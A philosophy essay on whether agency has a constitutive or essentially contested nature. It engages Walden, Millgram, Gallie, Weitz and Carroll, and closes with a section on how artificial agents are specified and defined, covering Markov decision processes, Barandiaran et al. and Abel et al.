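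Defenders of the two denials can disagree in the same way. Both can accept that C(F) is necessarily false for every contentful F, but a defender of the family-resemblance claim explains this by the many sorts of agents there happen to be, while a defender of the must-lack claim explains it by what agency is. The defender of the must-lack claim has to assert E[¬C(F)], which says that agency's nature rules out C(F). The defender of the family-resemblance claim only has to deny E[C(F)], which says that agency's nature requires C(F).

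Walden distinguishes his own view from the family-resemblance claim. He thinks that agency's indeterminacy follows necessarily from the central notion of agency, whereas any indeterminacy in a family-resemblance concept is incidental. Similarly, the soups that a town's cafés serve on a particular Tuesday may have no ingredient in common simply because the cooks made different choices, but a soup of the day has no fixed recipe because it is, by definition, whatever soup the cook chooses that day.

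Philosophers still disagree about whether a better definition could explain essence in terms of necessity. *Essence and Modality* (Bassford 2024), which shares its main title with Fine's paper, re-evaluates the attempt. Such a definition would have to add something to plain necessity in order to treat Socrates and his set differently, and the difference between the two denials would then depend on what was added. A philosopher who refuses to add anything should conclude that agency can lack a nature in only one way, and that the two denials are different reasons for believing that it lacks one.

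### Which positions can be true together

The must-lack claim can be true while the family-resemblance claim is false, as in the imagined year when programmers used only COBOL. If Ann and Bob had been the only agents there ever were, every agent would have aimed at self-understanding. But they could have shared that aim by accident, and what agency is might still have guaranteed that no such aim was constitutive of agency.

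The reverse combination is also possible, since agents might vary as much as games do without anything about agency guaranteeing that they do. Both denials could even be false of a kind that has no constitutive nature, because its members might all share a feature by accident while nothing about the kind explained why they didn't have to share it. Refuting both of Millgram's denials would therefore not prove constitutivists right.

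The must-lack claim conflicts with the view that agency's nature is unsettled. If it follows from what agency is that self-understanding is not constitutive, then whether self-understanding is constitutive is a settled question, and Walden denies that it is settled. A defender of the must-lack claim says that none of the disputed features is constitutive, while Walden thinks there is no settled answer for any of them. The two views are easy to confuse because both appeal to what agency is to explain why philosophers cannot find a definite nature for it.

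Walden's view also conflicts with the family-resemblance claim unless the exceptions are open to dispute. One clear case of an agent that lacks F shows that F is not constitutive of agency. Walden accepts this, so he does not rely on uncontroversial counterexamples. In the toy case, it can remain open whether self-understanding is constitutive only if it is also open whether Cleo is an agent.

In *Are you Serious?*, Millgram (2018) replies to Walden. He accepts that we will have to contest the concept of agency from now on, partly because new specializations will need their own versions of it. But he denies that this shows the concept was always open to contest. Newspapers have broken up into separate websites for news, comics and classified ads, but that doesn't mean there never were any newspapers.

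This is a sensible point about concepts, but it doesn't apply to constitutive natures as C(F) defines them. If C(F) was true in 1750, no agent could ever lack F, including agents born centuries later, so agency can't have had a constitutive nature in 1750 and lost it since. Millgram seems to mean that our ancestors had one concept of agency and that we need one or more successors to it. In that case, the must-lack claim might be true of what a newer concept covers and false of what the older one covered. Anyone who defends it as a claim about agency in general would have to say which concept she means and why the other doesn't matter.

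### Walden's paradox

To defend the must-lack claim, we have to show that the absence of a constitutive nature follows from what agency is. That seems to require saying what agency is first. But Walden argues that whatever we say will look very much like a constitutive nature. He calls this a kind of pragmatic paradox and finds it in the arguments he draws from Kant, Sartre and Millgram.

We can see the problem by letting G be whatever feature the argument starts from.

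1. C(G) is true.
2. If C(G) is true, then C(F) is false for every contentful F.
3. So C(F) is false for every contentful F.

If G is contentful, line 3 applies to G too and contradicts line 1. If line 2 is correct, the argument still shows that C(G) is false, because C(G) implies its own falsehood. But this eliminates only G. Suppose we thought agents don't have to make plans because they can reprogram themselves. If the argument shows that an agent needn't be able to reprogram itself, we lose our reason for saying it needn't make plans.

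If G is trivial, the contradiction disappears, but line 2 becomes very hard to defend. The fact that every agent can act seems to imply nothing about whether an agent has to make plans.

Walden says he doesn't see how anyone could reach the conclusion without paradox. He doesn't think this makes the conclusion false, but he thinks it makes a decisive argument less likely. This is reasonable, because a claim can be true even if any attempt to argue for it would defeat itself. For example, there was presumably a time when nobody had ever argued about anything, but anyone who argued for that claim at the time would have made it false.

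His remark needs qualifying, because if S5 is correct, we could show that agency necessarily lacks a constitutive nature without saying what agency is, by finding for each contentful feature an agent that lacks it. We would have to recognize these exceptions as agents, but people recognize games without a definition of "game". In practice, nobody could check every feature one at a time. Even a complete survey would show only that agency must lack a constitutive nature. It wouldn't explain why, and the must-lack claim differs from the weaker denial by including that explanation.

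### Separating the kind from its members

One way to avoid the paradox is to distinguish features of agency from features of agents. When we say the dodo is extinct, we are describing the species, not any individual bird. Likewise, lacking a constitutive nature is a feature of the kind, not of individual agents such as Ann or Bob. The must-lack claim is about features that agents have, so it does not apply to itself. Walden's phrase about a kind whose nature is to lack a nature would then mean that, because of what the kind is, its members don't have to share any contentful feature.

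Work on essence provides some support for this distinction. In *Generic Essence*, Correia separates questions about what a particular thing is from questions about what it is to be a man, to be wise or to think. In *Generic Essence, Objectual Essence, and Modality*, he argues that we cannot understand what it is to be wise, for example, in terms of the essences of objects. If we treat agency itself as an object, it could therefore have an essence even if there is very little to say about what it is to be an agent.

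A critic might try to revive the paradox by turning agency's lack of a constitutive nature into a feature of individual agents. If agency lacks such a nature, then every agent necessarily belongs to a kind that lacks one. But belonging to such a kind is as trivial a property as being such that there are infinitely many primes. It couldn't help explain why Ann is an agent, because she has it only by already being one.

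So the claim that agency must lack a fixed nature is consistent, but it still needs an argument. Kant, Sartre and Millgram start from features of individual agents, such as questioning one's inclinations or taking up a new way of life, and these are not features of agency as a kind.

A defender could look for a reason that concerns only the kind, and Millgram's comparison with software may suggest one. Programming has been open-ended because people keep inventing new styles, but no program has to invent anything. Similarly, perhaps somebody could always invent an agent without F, whichever feature F is. This wouldn't require every agent to be inventive. But we would need some reason to count each invention as an agent. For software, it is enough that a computer can carry out the instructions. Any equally informative answer about agents would describe something they have in common, and the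 paradox would return.

### Denying only definite features

A more promising repair is to weaken the claim. A soup of the day has no fixed recipe, but it has to be soup and the cook has to choose it. This isn't paradoxical, because the recipe varies with the cook's choice. Similarly, we could say that agency rules out any definite constitutive feature, such as making plans, but allow it one second-order feature, such as the ability to reprogram oneself. A second-order feature concerns how an agent acquires or changes its other features. The argument can then begin with the second-order feature without contradicting its conclusion.

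Walden finds something close to this repair in a remark by Millgram about Aristotelian categoricals, which are statements of how a species characteristically lives. For example, "Wolves hunt in packs" is true even though some wolves hunt alone. Millgram says that the most important categorical about human beings is that the categoricals true of us change from decade to decade. Walden answers that this remark contradicts itself unless it is an exception to its own claim.

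That is correct if Millgram means it as a permanent truth. It could also be a truth about the present period, and then it needs no exception. A notice saying that every notice on the board will come down by Friday can apply to itself. In the same way, Millgram's remark might stop being true if people settled into ways of life that no longer changed. This reading fits his later suggestion that agency may not always have been open to contest. But it does not support the must-lack claim, which is about what agency is, not what our species is currently like.

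On Walden's reading, the remark is consistent and has some content, but it concedes a good deal. Agency now has a constitutive nature, which includes whatever the second-order feature requires, such as the ability to notice that one's present methods are failing. Walden adds that someone who programs herself must represent what she adopts as a program. She can decide to become a milkman but not a mattress, because she knows that being a mattress is not a way for a person to live. A constitutivist could try to build a substantial account of agency from such requirements.

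It is also unclear whether the repaired claim excludes the features constitutivists have already proposed. Making a salad step by step is a definite way of acting, but Bratman's self-governing policies determine which desires a person treats as reasons, and Korsgaard's universal principles are supposed to be how an agent constitutes itself. Velleman could argue that someone who changes their way of life needs to make sense of the change. If these features are second-order, the repaired claim doesn't count against them. Classifying them as definite instead would require a criterion that doesn't simply count every constitutivist's proposal as definite.

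Piltdown Man also remains a problem for the repair, because he seems to be an agent although he can't reprogram himself. We could reply that this ability is constitutive only of human agency, which may be enough for Walden, since he writes mostly about human agency. He thinks three positions on agency's nature remain stable. The first is that agency has definite constitutive features, as knives and squirrels do. The second is a tentative pessimism that it has any. The third is that agency has a special nature, in which agents themselves set the limits within which they determine their lives. Walden finds the third most interesting and develops it by comparing agency with art.

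## Agency as an essentially contested kind

If agents themselves set the limits within which they determine their lives, they have to decide which aims and standards to live by. Walden asks how anyone could do this. A squirrel never has to make that decision, and neither does Piltdown Man, but someone who gives up one way of life for another needs a source for the new one.

### Making a new way of life

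Walden begins with the requirement that a person must see what she adopts as a way for a person to live, which ruled out becoming a mattress. He does not think this restricts us to the roles our society already recognizes, because such a restriction would rule out invention and leave unexplained how we came to have so many roles. He suggests that people usually make new programs by modifying old ones. For example, a VLSI engineer, who designs very densely packed computer chips, is a kind of engineer, and a comics inker is a kind of visual artist. People occasionally work out such modifications in the abstract, but more often they look at how those around them live and learn from experience what to change.

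Other people also limit how far a modification can go. A Cobra gunner fires the weapons of an attack helicopter, so he depends on others for the helicopter and for a pilot to fly it. He also needs the right people to recognize him as competent, because climbing into a Cobra and firing the cannon wouldn't be enough to make him a Cobra gunner. Likewise, a woman who lectures on eighteenth-century French poetry is not a French professor unless students, colleagues and university administrators treat her as one. Which program someone is running depends partly on what other people accept.

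Walden argues that roles depend on how people collectively understand them, even in solitary lives. An anchorite, who withdraws from the world for religious reasons, and someone who goes to the woods to experiment with simple living, as Henry David Thoreau did, might both live alone in a bare room. Walden says the difference between them depends on this collective understanding, so it isn't a brute fact like the difference between gold and pyrite. To live as an anchorite, a person must do things, such as praying, that would let a hypothetical spectator tell the two roles apart. Someone who decides to become an anchorite therefore accepts a limit set by what such spectators could recognize.

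People are under two opposing pressures. They want new ways of life that suit their needs and circumstances better than the old ones, but if everybody were too inventive, nobody could coordinate and the new ways of life would fail. Walden thinks artists are in the same predicament. Trite work is bad art or not art at all, but work so outlandish that no possible audience could recognize it as art isn't art either. The critic Harold Bloom described a similar strain in poets, who strive for originality while knowing that they can't escape their tradition.

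The boundaries of art are therefore never settled, though it doesn't follow that anything could be art. The next gifted artist may move the boundaries, and audiences may resist. Walden thinks the same is true of human agency. Someone who takes up a new program offers other people a conception of how to live, much as an artist offers them a work. They may go along with it or not, depending on whether they find it good or bad, sensible or silly. Since no principle limits what people might invent, he expects this process to go on indefinitely. He concludes that agency has a constitutive but indeterminate nature.

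This indeterminacy is different from vagueness. "Bald" is vague because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, but everyone agrees that baldness is a matter of how much hair you have. Korsgaard and Velleman disagree about what agency is, not just about where it begins on an agreed scale. The indeterminacy of agency also differs from the accidental variety of games, because on Walden's view agency would remain open to dispute even if everyone lived in much the same way.

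### Gallie's champions

Gallie (1956) introduced the phrase "essentially contested" in *Essentially Contested Concepts* to explain why some disputes never end although the people in them argue sensibly. He imagined several teams playing a game similar to skittles. One team relies on the speed of its bowling, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. The game has no points system and no judges. The team with the most and loudest supporters counts as the effective champions for the time being, but every other team's supporters still call their own side the champions because they believe it is playing the game best.

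Perhaps these people are only talking past one another. If one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, each may be the best at what it does. Gallie answers that they can be competing for a single title if every team developed its style by imitating the same original players, whose way of playing they all accept as the model. That way of playing was complex, so some people could reasonably admire its speed most and others its direction.

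Gallie drew seven conditions from this example. The first five in the table define an essentially contested concept, and the other two help to distinguish it from a concept that is merely confused. He applied them to democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life as well as to art, and admitted that none of these fits perfectly. The last column is an attempt to apply the conditions to agency, which he did not discuss.

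| Condition | Art | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| To apply the concept is to credit something with a valued achievement. | Mostly true. | Doubtful, since a thief is as much an agent as a nurse. |
| The achievement is complex, though people value it as a whole. | True. | True of a well-run life, which takes planning, control and good judgment. |
| People can rank its parts differently. | Some stress the work, others the audience's response or the artist's aim. | Bratman stresses policies and Velleman self-understanding. |
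| It can change in ways that nobody can predict. | True. | True of ways of life, but less clearly true of agency. |
| Each party knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and sees some point in their criteria. | True of intelligent artists and critics. | True of philosophers, but not of most agents. |
| The rival uses descend from an exemplar whose authority all accept. | There are several traditions, not one. | Perhaps ordinary intentional action by adults. |
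| Competition between the uses probably helps to sustain or develop the exemplar's achievement. | Arguable. | Arguable for ways of living. |

Agency has most trouble meeting Gallie's condition that the concept must describe a valued achievement. Gallie thought this condition mattered, and he suspected that no purely naturalistic concept would satisfy the others. If two people only want to describe some facts, and two descriptions are equally good, it would normally be absurd to insist on one. They have a reason to disagree when they also use the description to judge what is worth admiring.

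A defender of Walden could say that philosophers do use "agency" for an achievement. Korsgaard, for example, thinks that a movement produced by only a part of me falls short of being my action. But that achievement is full or ideal agency, and the original question was what it takes to be an agent at all. In the skittles example, the supporters argue about which team is playing best, but none doubts that the other teams are playing. If agency is like the championship, people might argue forever about who governs herself best while agreeing that everyone concerned is an agent.

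Art suits Walden's purpose better than skittles because we can say "this is a work of art" either to classify a thing or to praise it. A dispute about whether something is good art can then easily become a dispute about whether it is art at all. But the example of art also raises the question of whether constant invention really prevents us from defining a thing.

### Does invention rule out a definition?

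In *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics*, Weitz (1956) argued that artists' continual creation of new kinds of work makes it logically impossible for art to have a set of defining properties. He also surveyed the best-known theories of art, including those that define it as significant form or the expression of emotion, and found that each leaves out something central to the others. His argument doesn't rest on these failures, though.

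Weitz takes most of his examples from literature. He thinks that when people ask whether *Finnegans Wake* is a novel, they have to decide whether to extend the word to a book that resembles accepted novels in some respects and differs from them in others. They aren't checking for a property that defines novels. They could also invent another word, as people did when they called a certain object a mobile and not a sculpture. A critic may close a concept for a special purpose. Someone who studies only the surviving Greek tragedies can list what they have in common, because no more will be written. But Weitz thinks it would be ludicrous to close the concept of tragedy itself, since that would shut out the creativity that art depends on.

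Weitz borrowed from Wittgenstein's remarks on games, so philosophers usually discuss him as a family-resemblance theorist. But his main argument is closer to the must-lack claim, because he infers from what art is like that it can have no definition. The argument also faces a similar difficulty, since it starts from a claim about the nature of art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* records the reply that a definition could require novelty. It adds that things can keep their identity while they change, and that people can have principled grounds for extending a concept to a new case.

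Carroll (2011), in *Art in an Expanded Field*, sets out the argument in steps and finds fault with nearly all of them. In outline:

1. Art is constantly open to innovation.
2. Nothing that is constantly open to innovation can be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions.
3. Suppose that art can be defined in this way.
4. Then art is not constantly open to innovation, which contradicts the first step.

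Carroll's deepest objection is that "art" changes its meaning in the course of Weitz's argument. The practice of art is constantly open to innovation, but most individual works are not. Leonardo, for example, finished with his *Virgin and Child with Saint Anne* long ago, and nobody is going to add to it. The theorists Weitz attacks were trying to define a work of art, and the practice could keep changing even if every work it produced satisfied the same conditions.

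Carroll also denies the second step, citing definitions by George Dickie and Arthur Danto that allow any innovation. On Dickie's later definition, roughly, a work of art is an artifact of a kind made for presentation to an artworld public. Both a marble nude and Marcel Duchamp's snow shovel can meet this definition, so it can stay fixed no matter what new works look like.

The same points count against Walden. A teacher who retrains as a Cobra gunner begins a new way of life, and the first person to do the job created one. Neither challenged anybody's view of what it is to be an agent. Both were agents before they took the job, while they were deciding, and when they started. A new career is normally a new instance of agency rather than a new conception of it, just as a new novel is normally a new work of art. Walden overlooks this difference when he describes a new program, in the same sentence,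 as a conception of how to adapt to a particular niche and as a conception of agency. A view about how to live in one niche doesn't have to include a view of what makes someone an agent.

Walden's remarks about recognition have a similar gap. If no university will have anything to do with a man, he isn't a French professor, but he is still an agent who wanted to become a professor and failed. Walden moves from professors to agents by describing a human agent as someone who successfully programs himself. But success seems too much to require of human agents, just as it is too much to require of squirrels that try to hide nuts.

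Walden could reply that some ways of life do cast doubt on a proposed account of the nature of agency. Suppose a woman gives up all her plans and policies on principle. She does whatever occurs to her each day, and seems to live well. A philosopher who claims that every agent must have policies will have to say that she is no longer an agent, and other people may disagree, partly because of what they think of her life. Her new way of living would then have started a dispute about what agency is.

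I think this reply succeeds for features such as having policies or seeking challenges, which someone could choose to live without. But adopting a new way of life requires choosing it, keeping to it for a while and controlling one's own movements, so nobody can cast doubt on these features by adopting a way of life that lacks them. Walden's argument may therefore cast doubt on the richer proposals about agency, but it doesn't affect Kelley's view that agents control what they do.

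New programs may also be less radical than Walden suggests when he writes of "the creation of new human essence". Adajian (2024), in *Notes to The Definition of Art*, reports Dominic Lopes's suggestion that new arts arise by analogy with existing ones, and infers that the new arts presumably share significant properties with the existing ones. If people make new programs by modifying old ones, each new program will probably share a good deal with the one it came from. The programs might still have no feature common to all of them, since every modification might drop something different. But the typical innovator would not be doing anything that makes us wonder whether she is an agent.

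### Has agency always been open to dispute?

Carroll also calls it parochial to assume that art is constantly open to innovation. Western artists have prized novelty at least since the avant-garde of the nineteenth century, but innovation wasn't considered essential in the European Middle Ages or during long stretches of Chinese art history. The realistic style that appeared under the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten was the opposite of what people expected art to be.

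Ways of life have a similar history. In many societies, most people have expected to live much as their parents did, and they may have felt little of the pressure to innovate that Walden describes. He can answer that innovation was always possible, whether or not anyone wanted it. That would be enough for the claim that no principle limits what people might try. But the comparison with art relies on something stronger, since a contented farmer can ignore the demand for originality in a way that artists can't.

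Millgram answers, in only a paragraph near the end of his 2018 reply, that we have to contest agency now but may not always have had to. He is also responding there to Nguyen's *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, which makes a comparable claim about thinking for oneself. Nguyen argues that the growth of science has revealed that intellectual autonomy was always several different things, such as understanding the reasons for a belief and choosing whom to trust when we can't understand them. These can conflict, since trusting an expert is most useful when we can't follow what she is doing.

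Millgram therefore addresses the claim that agency is contested, but not the argument for it. He doesn't discuss whether new ways of life need recognition, or whether an agent's predicament is like an artist's. He also assumes that our ancestors were a different sort of creature, much less specialized and more stable than we are. Walden could reply that they could already question how they lived, as Kant's first free human being did, and that his argument requires only this ability.

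### Lasting disputes and settled facts

Walden says that constitutivist arguments will fail because "it is necessarily an ongoing debate" whether any given principle is constitutive. But an endless debate would show only that people will never all agree, and he needs to show that the matter is unsettled in the sense introduced earlier. There may be a fact about what agency is even if people always disagree about it, just as there is a fact about what Caesar ate for breakfast.

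The best reply is that some facts depend on what people accept. Whether shells are money on an island depends on whether the islanders take them in payment. If half the islanders take them and half refuse, no hidden fact about the shells would prove one half right. Being a French professor is plainly a fact of this sort, and being an anchorite may be one too. If being an agent also depended on what people accept, a permanent disagreement about agency could leave its nature really unsettled.

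But agency doesn't appear to depend on acceptance in this way. If a whole society refused to regard its slaves as agents, they would still be agents, and the society would be wrong. Walden might answer that suitable spectators could recognize the slaves' ways of life, even if nobody around them does. That gives the right result, but it does so because a suitable spectator is one who would notice that the slaves are making choices and acting on them, which they were doing before anyone noticed. Recognition then helps us find out who is an agent without helping to make anyone an agent.

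The argument also applies only to human beings and anything else that can take up new ways of life. Squirrels don't innovate in this way or seek recognition for it, and their agency may have a definite nature. Walden can accept this, since he and the constitutivists he criticizes are mostly concerned with human agency. But the restricted argument doesn't rule out a nature, however thin, that human beings share with squirrels.

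### Taste and the unity of a contested kind

Even if the boundaries of agency are open, we need to know why it is one kind with disputed boundaries and not several kinds that people confuse. To explain this, Gallie relied on a shared exemplar, while Walden relies on taste, at least in the case of art. Suppose my idea of art centres on Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* and yours on Greek pottery. Walden thinks we don't conclude that we are talking about two different things, "Wagnart" and "Potterart", because we also disagree about whether the opera is transcendent or flaccid and whether the pottery is graceful or lifeless.

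He takes two observations about such judgments from Kant. The first is that if I judge that a poem is beautiful, I take myself to be right, not just to be reporting that I enjoyed it, so if you judge otherwise, we really disagree. The second is that I am not applying a rule, as I would be if I judged that a table was square. Nobody has ever found rules that pick out all and only the beautiful poems. So our conceptions of art compete with each other because we both claim to be right, and the competition can continue because we have no rules to settle it.

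This explains how a disagreement about beauty can be both real and endless, but I doubt that it explains what unifies art. Two people can disagree just as seriously about whether a sunset is beautiful without thinking that the sunset is art. Similarly, if you find the hermit's life admirable and I find it silly, we have a real disagreement about how to live, but we may still agree entirely about what an agent is and that the hermit is one.

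Walden gives taste a second role, which bears more directly on agency. Millgram had argued that specialists in different fields now reason by such different standards that they are "logical aliens" to one another. Walden points out that if they can't understand each other, they can't take part in a common dispute about agency either. Millgram proposed asking what each field's intellectual tools do and how to improve them. Walden objects that this judges every field by an engineer's standards, which is unfair to people who don't care about being useful, such as the aesthetes in Gilbert and Sullivan's operetta *Patience*. The operetta makes them look silly, but not by showing that they solve problems inefficiently. Walden thinks such judgments of taste can start a conversation in which neither side has to accept the other's rules.

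Millgram replies that taste is just as specialized as everything else. You have to be a programmer to see that code is clumsy, and a barista to see that a shot of espresso is just right. An argument that philosophers find elegant can strike a historian as roundabout and fragile. Appealing to anyone's taste would therefore be unfair to people in other fields, the same complaint Walden made about the engineering approach.

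Walden accepted that judgments of taste can be biased against the unfamiliar, but he thinks a good critic can overcome this because the bias isn't built into a rule. The espresso example fits his view quite well, because a barista can teach a customer what to look for. That takes time, so Millgram is probably right that taste won't help much when we need to know whether to trust an expert's results. But Walden hoped only to keep specialists talking to one another, which they can do even if their tastes differ.

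### What is left for constitutivists

If agency is essentially contested, no constitutivist can show that a particular aim or principle binds everyone who acts. Someone who wants an easy life, for instance, could design one and live it. Katsafanas, who thinks agents are committed to seeking challenges, may criticize her life as dull, but on Walden's view he can't rule it out in advance as contrary to the nature of agency.

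Some constitutivists could answer that their favoured feature is a condition of having the dispute about agency, not a position in it. Velleman is well placed to give this answer, because a person who wants others to recognize her new way of life has to make it intelligible to them, and she could hardly do so if it made no sense to her. Walden's emphasis on recognition therefore gives Velleman some support, but Velleman would still need to show that the person must aim at self-understanding whenever she acts.

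Gallie's account suggests a more modest role for the others. He describes a wavering supporter who sees another team play and suddenly understands better what he had always valued in the original players. He can reasonably change sides, even though supporters with firmer loyalties are impressed by the same match without switching. Similarly, Korsgaard's theory may give someone who is already unhappy with her divided life a good reason to live by principle. She would be responding to an argument and not merely to a change of mood. But constitutivists wanted a norm that also binds people who are unmoved by the theory.

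Walden thinks that one of their ambitions may nevertheless succeed. His suggestion is roughly this:

1. Nobody can program herself without taking part in the dispute over what agency is.
2. To take part in it, she must recognize that other people have standing in how she behaves.
3. This kind of recognition is the essential ingredient of contractualist moral theories, which base morality on what people can justify to one another.
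4. So agents are committed to living by a more or less contractualist morality.

He presents this as a sketch, admits that he has left the details of recognition obscure, and cites a 2012 paper for a similar argument. The conclusion would be striking, because morality would depend on agency even though agency has no settled principles.

The sketch may conflict with the rest of Walden's view. The argument works only if it is settled that every human agent must recognize that others have standing. But this is an interesting feature, and Walden says that any interesting principle or aim must be open to contestation. He can avoid the conflict by treating this recognition as a condition of taking part in the dispute, as listening is a condition of having a debate. This is coherent, but Velleman could make the same move. Walden would then need to show that recognizing others' standing really is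 such a condition.

But people can depend on recognition without respecting those who give it. A con man who poses as a doctor needs his patients to accept him as one. He studies what they expect and adjusts his manner to suit, so they constrain what he does, but he doesn't think they have any claim on him. Contractualists need people to regard one another as entitled to object, and the con man's way of life doesn't require that.

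People also need recognition from far fewer others than morality covers. The Cobra gunner needs it from pilots and officers, but not from the people he is firing at, to whom a contractualist would most want him to justify himself. The anchorite is an even harder case, since her spectators are hypothetical. She has to live in a way that an observer could in principle identify, and she can do that without thinking about any actual person.

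Walden argues in his defence that agents, like artists, can't opt out of the dispute. An artist may despise the public, work only for posterity or try to scandalize the critics, but Walden doesn't think that someone completely indifferent to how anyone receives the work is making art. This is debatable, because a woman who paints for her own satisfaction and burns every canvas seems to be an artist. Adajian notes that, on one view of such kinds, works of art can exist outside any institution. Even if Walden is right about art, his examples don't help him with morality, because an artist who wants to scandalize the critics needs them to be there but doesn't need to think that they have any say in what she does.

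Walden could strengthen the second step by requiring people to take part in good faith. To argue with someone in good faith, I have to treat her as someone who might be right, which is at least close to the respect contractualists have in mind. But the con man and the gunner can choose and pursue their ways of life without arguing with anyone in good faith. The only recognition they need is too thin to support morality. Walden begins his paper by charging that constitutivists equivocate between a thin and a richer notion of agency, and his own argument is open to the same charge about recognition.

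## Specifying artificial agents

Someone who builds an artificial agent has to decide what it will detect, what it will be able to do, and what will count as doing it well, without waiting for philosophers to agree about what agency is. Walden and the other philosophers discussed so far don't apply their views of agency to such systems. The inferences below from Walden's view are therefore new, and he might not accept them.

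### The standard form

Researchers in artificial intelligence use the word "agent" very broadly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook applies it to anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. To turn this into a specification, an engineer has to define the boundary between the system and its environment, the system's inputs and outputs, and an objective.

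In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The standard way to write down such a problem is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- S, the set of states that the environment can be in;
- A, the set of actions available to the system;
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s;
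- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count.

At each step t, the system receives the state sₜ and chooses an action aₜ. Its policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The objective is to find the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …],

where E means the average over all the ways events could go, weighted by their probability. Many real systems receive only partial information about the state, so engineers often add a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state.

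Suppose a delivery robot can either drop off a nearby parcel now for a reward of 4 or fetch a larger one and earn 6 two steps later. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the larger parcel is worth 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, so the robot should fetch it. If γ is 0.5, the larger parcel is worth only 1.5, so the robot should deliver the nearby one. The best policy changes with γ even though the robot's motors and sensors stay the same.

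These symbols don't specify where the boundary between the system and its environment lies, so an engineer can treat the robot's battery as part of either one. They also don't determine whether the system is an agent, since tossing a coin at every step is a policy too.

### Goals from inside and outside

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complain that definitions like the textbook's rely on intuitive notions of sensing and acting. Their own definition has three conditions, and they argue that a system must meet each one without an observer's help.

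The first is individuality, meaning that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a workplace only because it suits us to group them. If an agent's boundary also depended on an observer, that observer would be an agent whose own boundary needed another observer, and so on endlessly. A living cell avoids this regress because its chemical reactions produce the membrane that contains them.

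The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be an active source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must be able to change the conditions of its interaction with the environment, at least at certain times. A diver does this when she jumps off a cliff, although gravity causes nearly all of her motion afterwards. Supplying the energy is not an adequate criterion, because a gliding bird supplies very little. Measuring correlations is not adequate either, because someone who falls off the cliff moves in almost the same way as the diver.

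The third condition is normativity, which means that an agent has norms of its own that it can fail to meet. Planets, by contrast, can't fail to obey the laws of nature. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person who has them, but they aren't her actions because they don't serve any of her norms. A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three conditions.

On this account, systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, for example by optimizing a function that someone else has fixed, should not serve as models of agency. That appears to exclude any system whose only norms come from an R chosen by its designer, but it doesn't exclude all machines. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly allow for agents without a metabolism, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the definition requires one. They suggest that a robot might maintain its habits as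 a cell maintains its chemistry. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still grounds agency in systems that maintain themselves far from equilibrium, which requires a constant supply of energy.

It is less clear why a norm's origin should matter so much. Children get most of their norms from other people, and Barandiaran and colleagues accept that people can internalize social norms and succeed or fail by them. Perhaps a machine could do the same with its designer's reward function. Their best reply is that a person's success or failure affects her, while a program with a low score runs just as well as one with a high score. But that reply makes the norm's origin irrelevant, because the problem is then that the score has no effect on the program.

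### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, build on the same definition but reach a very different conclusion. They ask whether we could simply measure agency in a system. They list four conditions for agency, counting the pursuit of a goal separately from adaptivity, the adjustment of outputs in response to inputs. They argue that applying any of the four requires a prior choice, and they call a full set of these choices a reference frame.

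The simplest choice is where to draw the agent's boundary. If a learning system uses a neural network to process what its camera records, we can count the whole network as part of the agent or only its last few layers, and this choice changes some of the quantities that interest researchers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in our causal model, as Kenton and colleagues noted when they developed a method for finding agents in such models. Whether a system is adaptive depends on what we count as a change in behaviour. A policy that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the policy counts.

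The argument about goals relies on a result from research on inferring rewards from behaviour. If the reward function R is zero everywhere, J(π) is zero for every policy, so every policy is optimal and anything a system does is consistent with R. We can also say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. We need a further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless.

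This shows that behaviour alone does not determine a system's goal. Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of a principle arbitrary, which doesn't follow. If we open a window in winter, a working thermostat turns up the heating and the broken one doesn't. Crediting the working thermostat with a goal helps us predict this, while crediting the rock with one adds nothing to what we already know about gravity. Abel and colleagues mention predictive usefulness as a possible way to choose a frame, and admit that they have neither a formal definition of frames nor a formal proof of their claim. Barandiaran and colleagues would also reject the argument about boundaries, because they think a cell has a boundary whether or not anyone draws one. Their requirement that an agent define itself is missing from the four conditions, although it is the part of their account most relevant to whether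 agency depends on a frame.

Frame-dependence may sound like a denial that agency has a nature, but it is neither of Millgram's two denials. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track. Whether she is moving depends on the frame, but motion still has a definite nature, since to move is to change position over time relative to some frame. We can write A(x, f) for "x is an agent relative to frame f". Frame-dependence then means that, for some x, f and g,

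A(x, f) ∧ ¬A(x, g).

This is compatible with Abel and colleagues' view that every agent must meet the same four conditions in every frame. They therefore reject the family-resemblance claim, at least if the conditions have real content, and their view gives no support to the must-lack claim. The conditions would lose most of their content if we could always find an acceptable frame in which a rock satisfies them, so the view needs limits on which frames are acceptable.

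It also differs from Walden's view. Two people who disagree about whether a passenger is at rest or moving can both be right, and they will stop arguing once each names a frame, while the supporters of Gallie's rival teams would go on arguing. The first two could still argue about which frame people ought to use, and if nothing settled that question, a dispute of the kind Walden describes might begin.

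### Looking for agents in a small universe

Most specifications begin with a boundary that somebody has chosen. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, instead begins with a simple universe and tries to identify which parts of it are agents. His universes are finite multivariate Markov chains, which are sets of variables that take new values at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the values at the step before. A well-known example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid.

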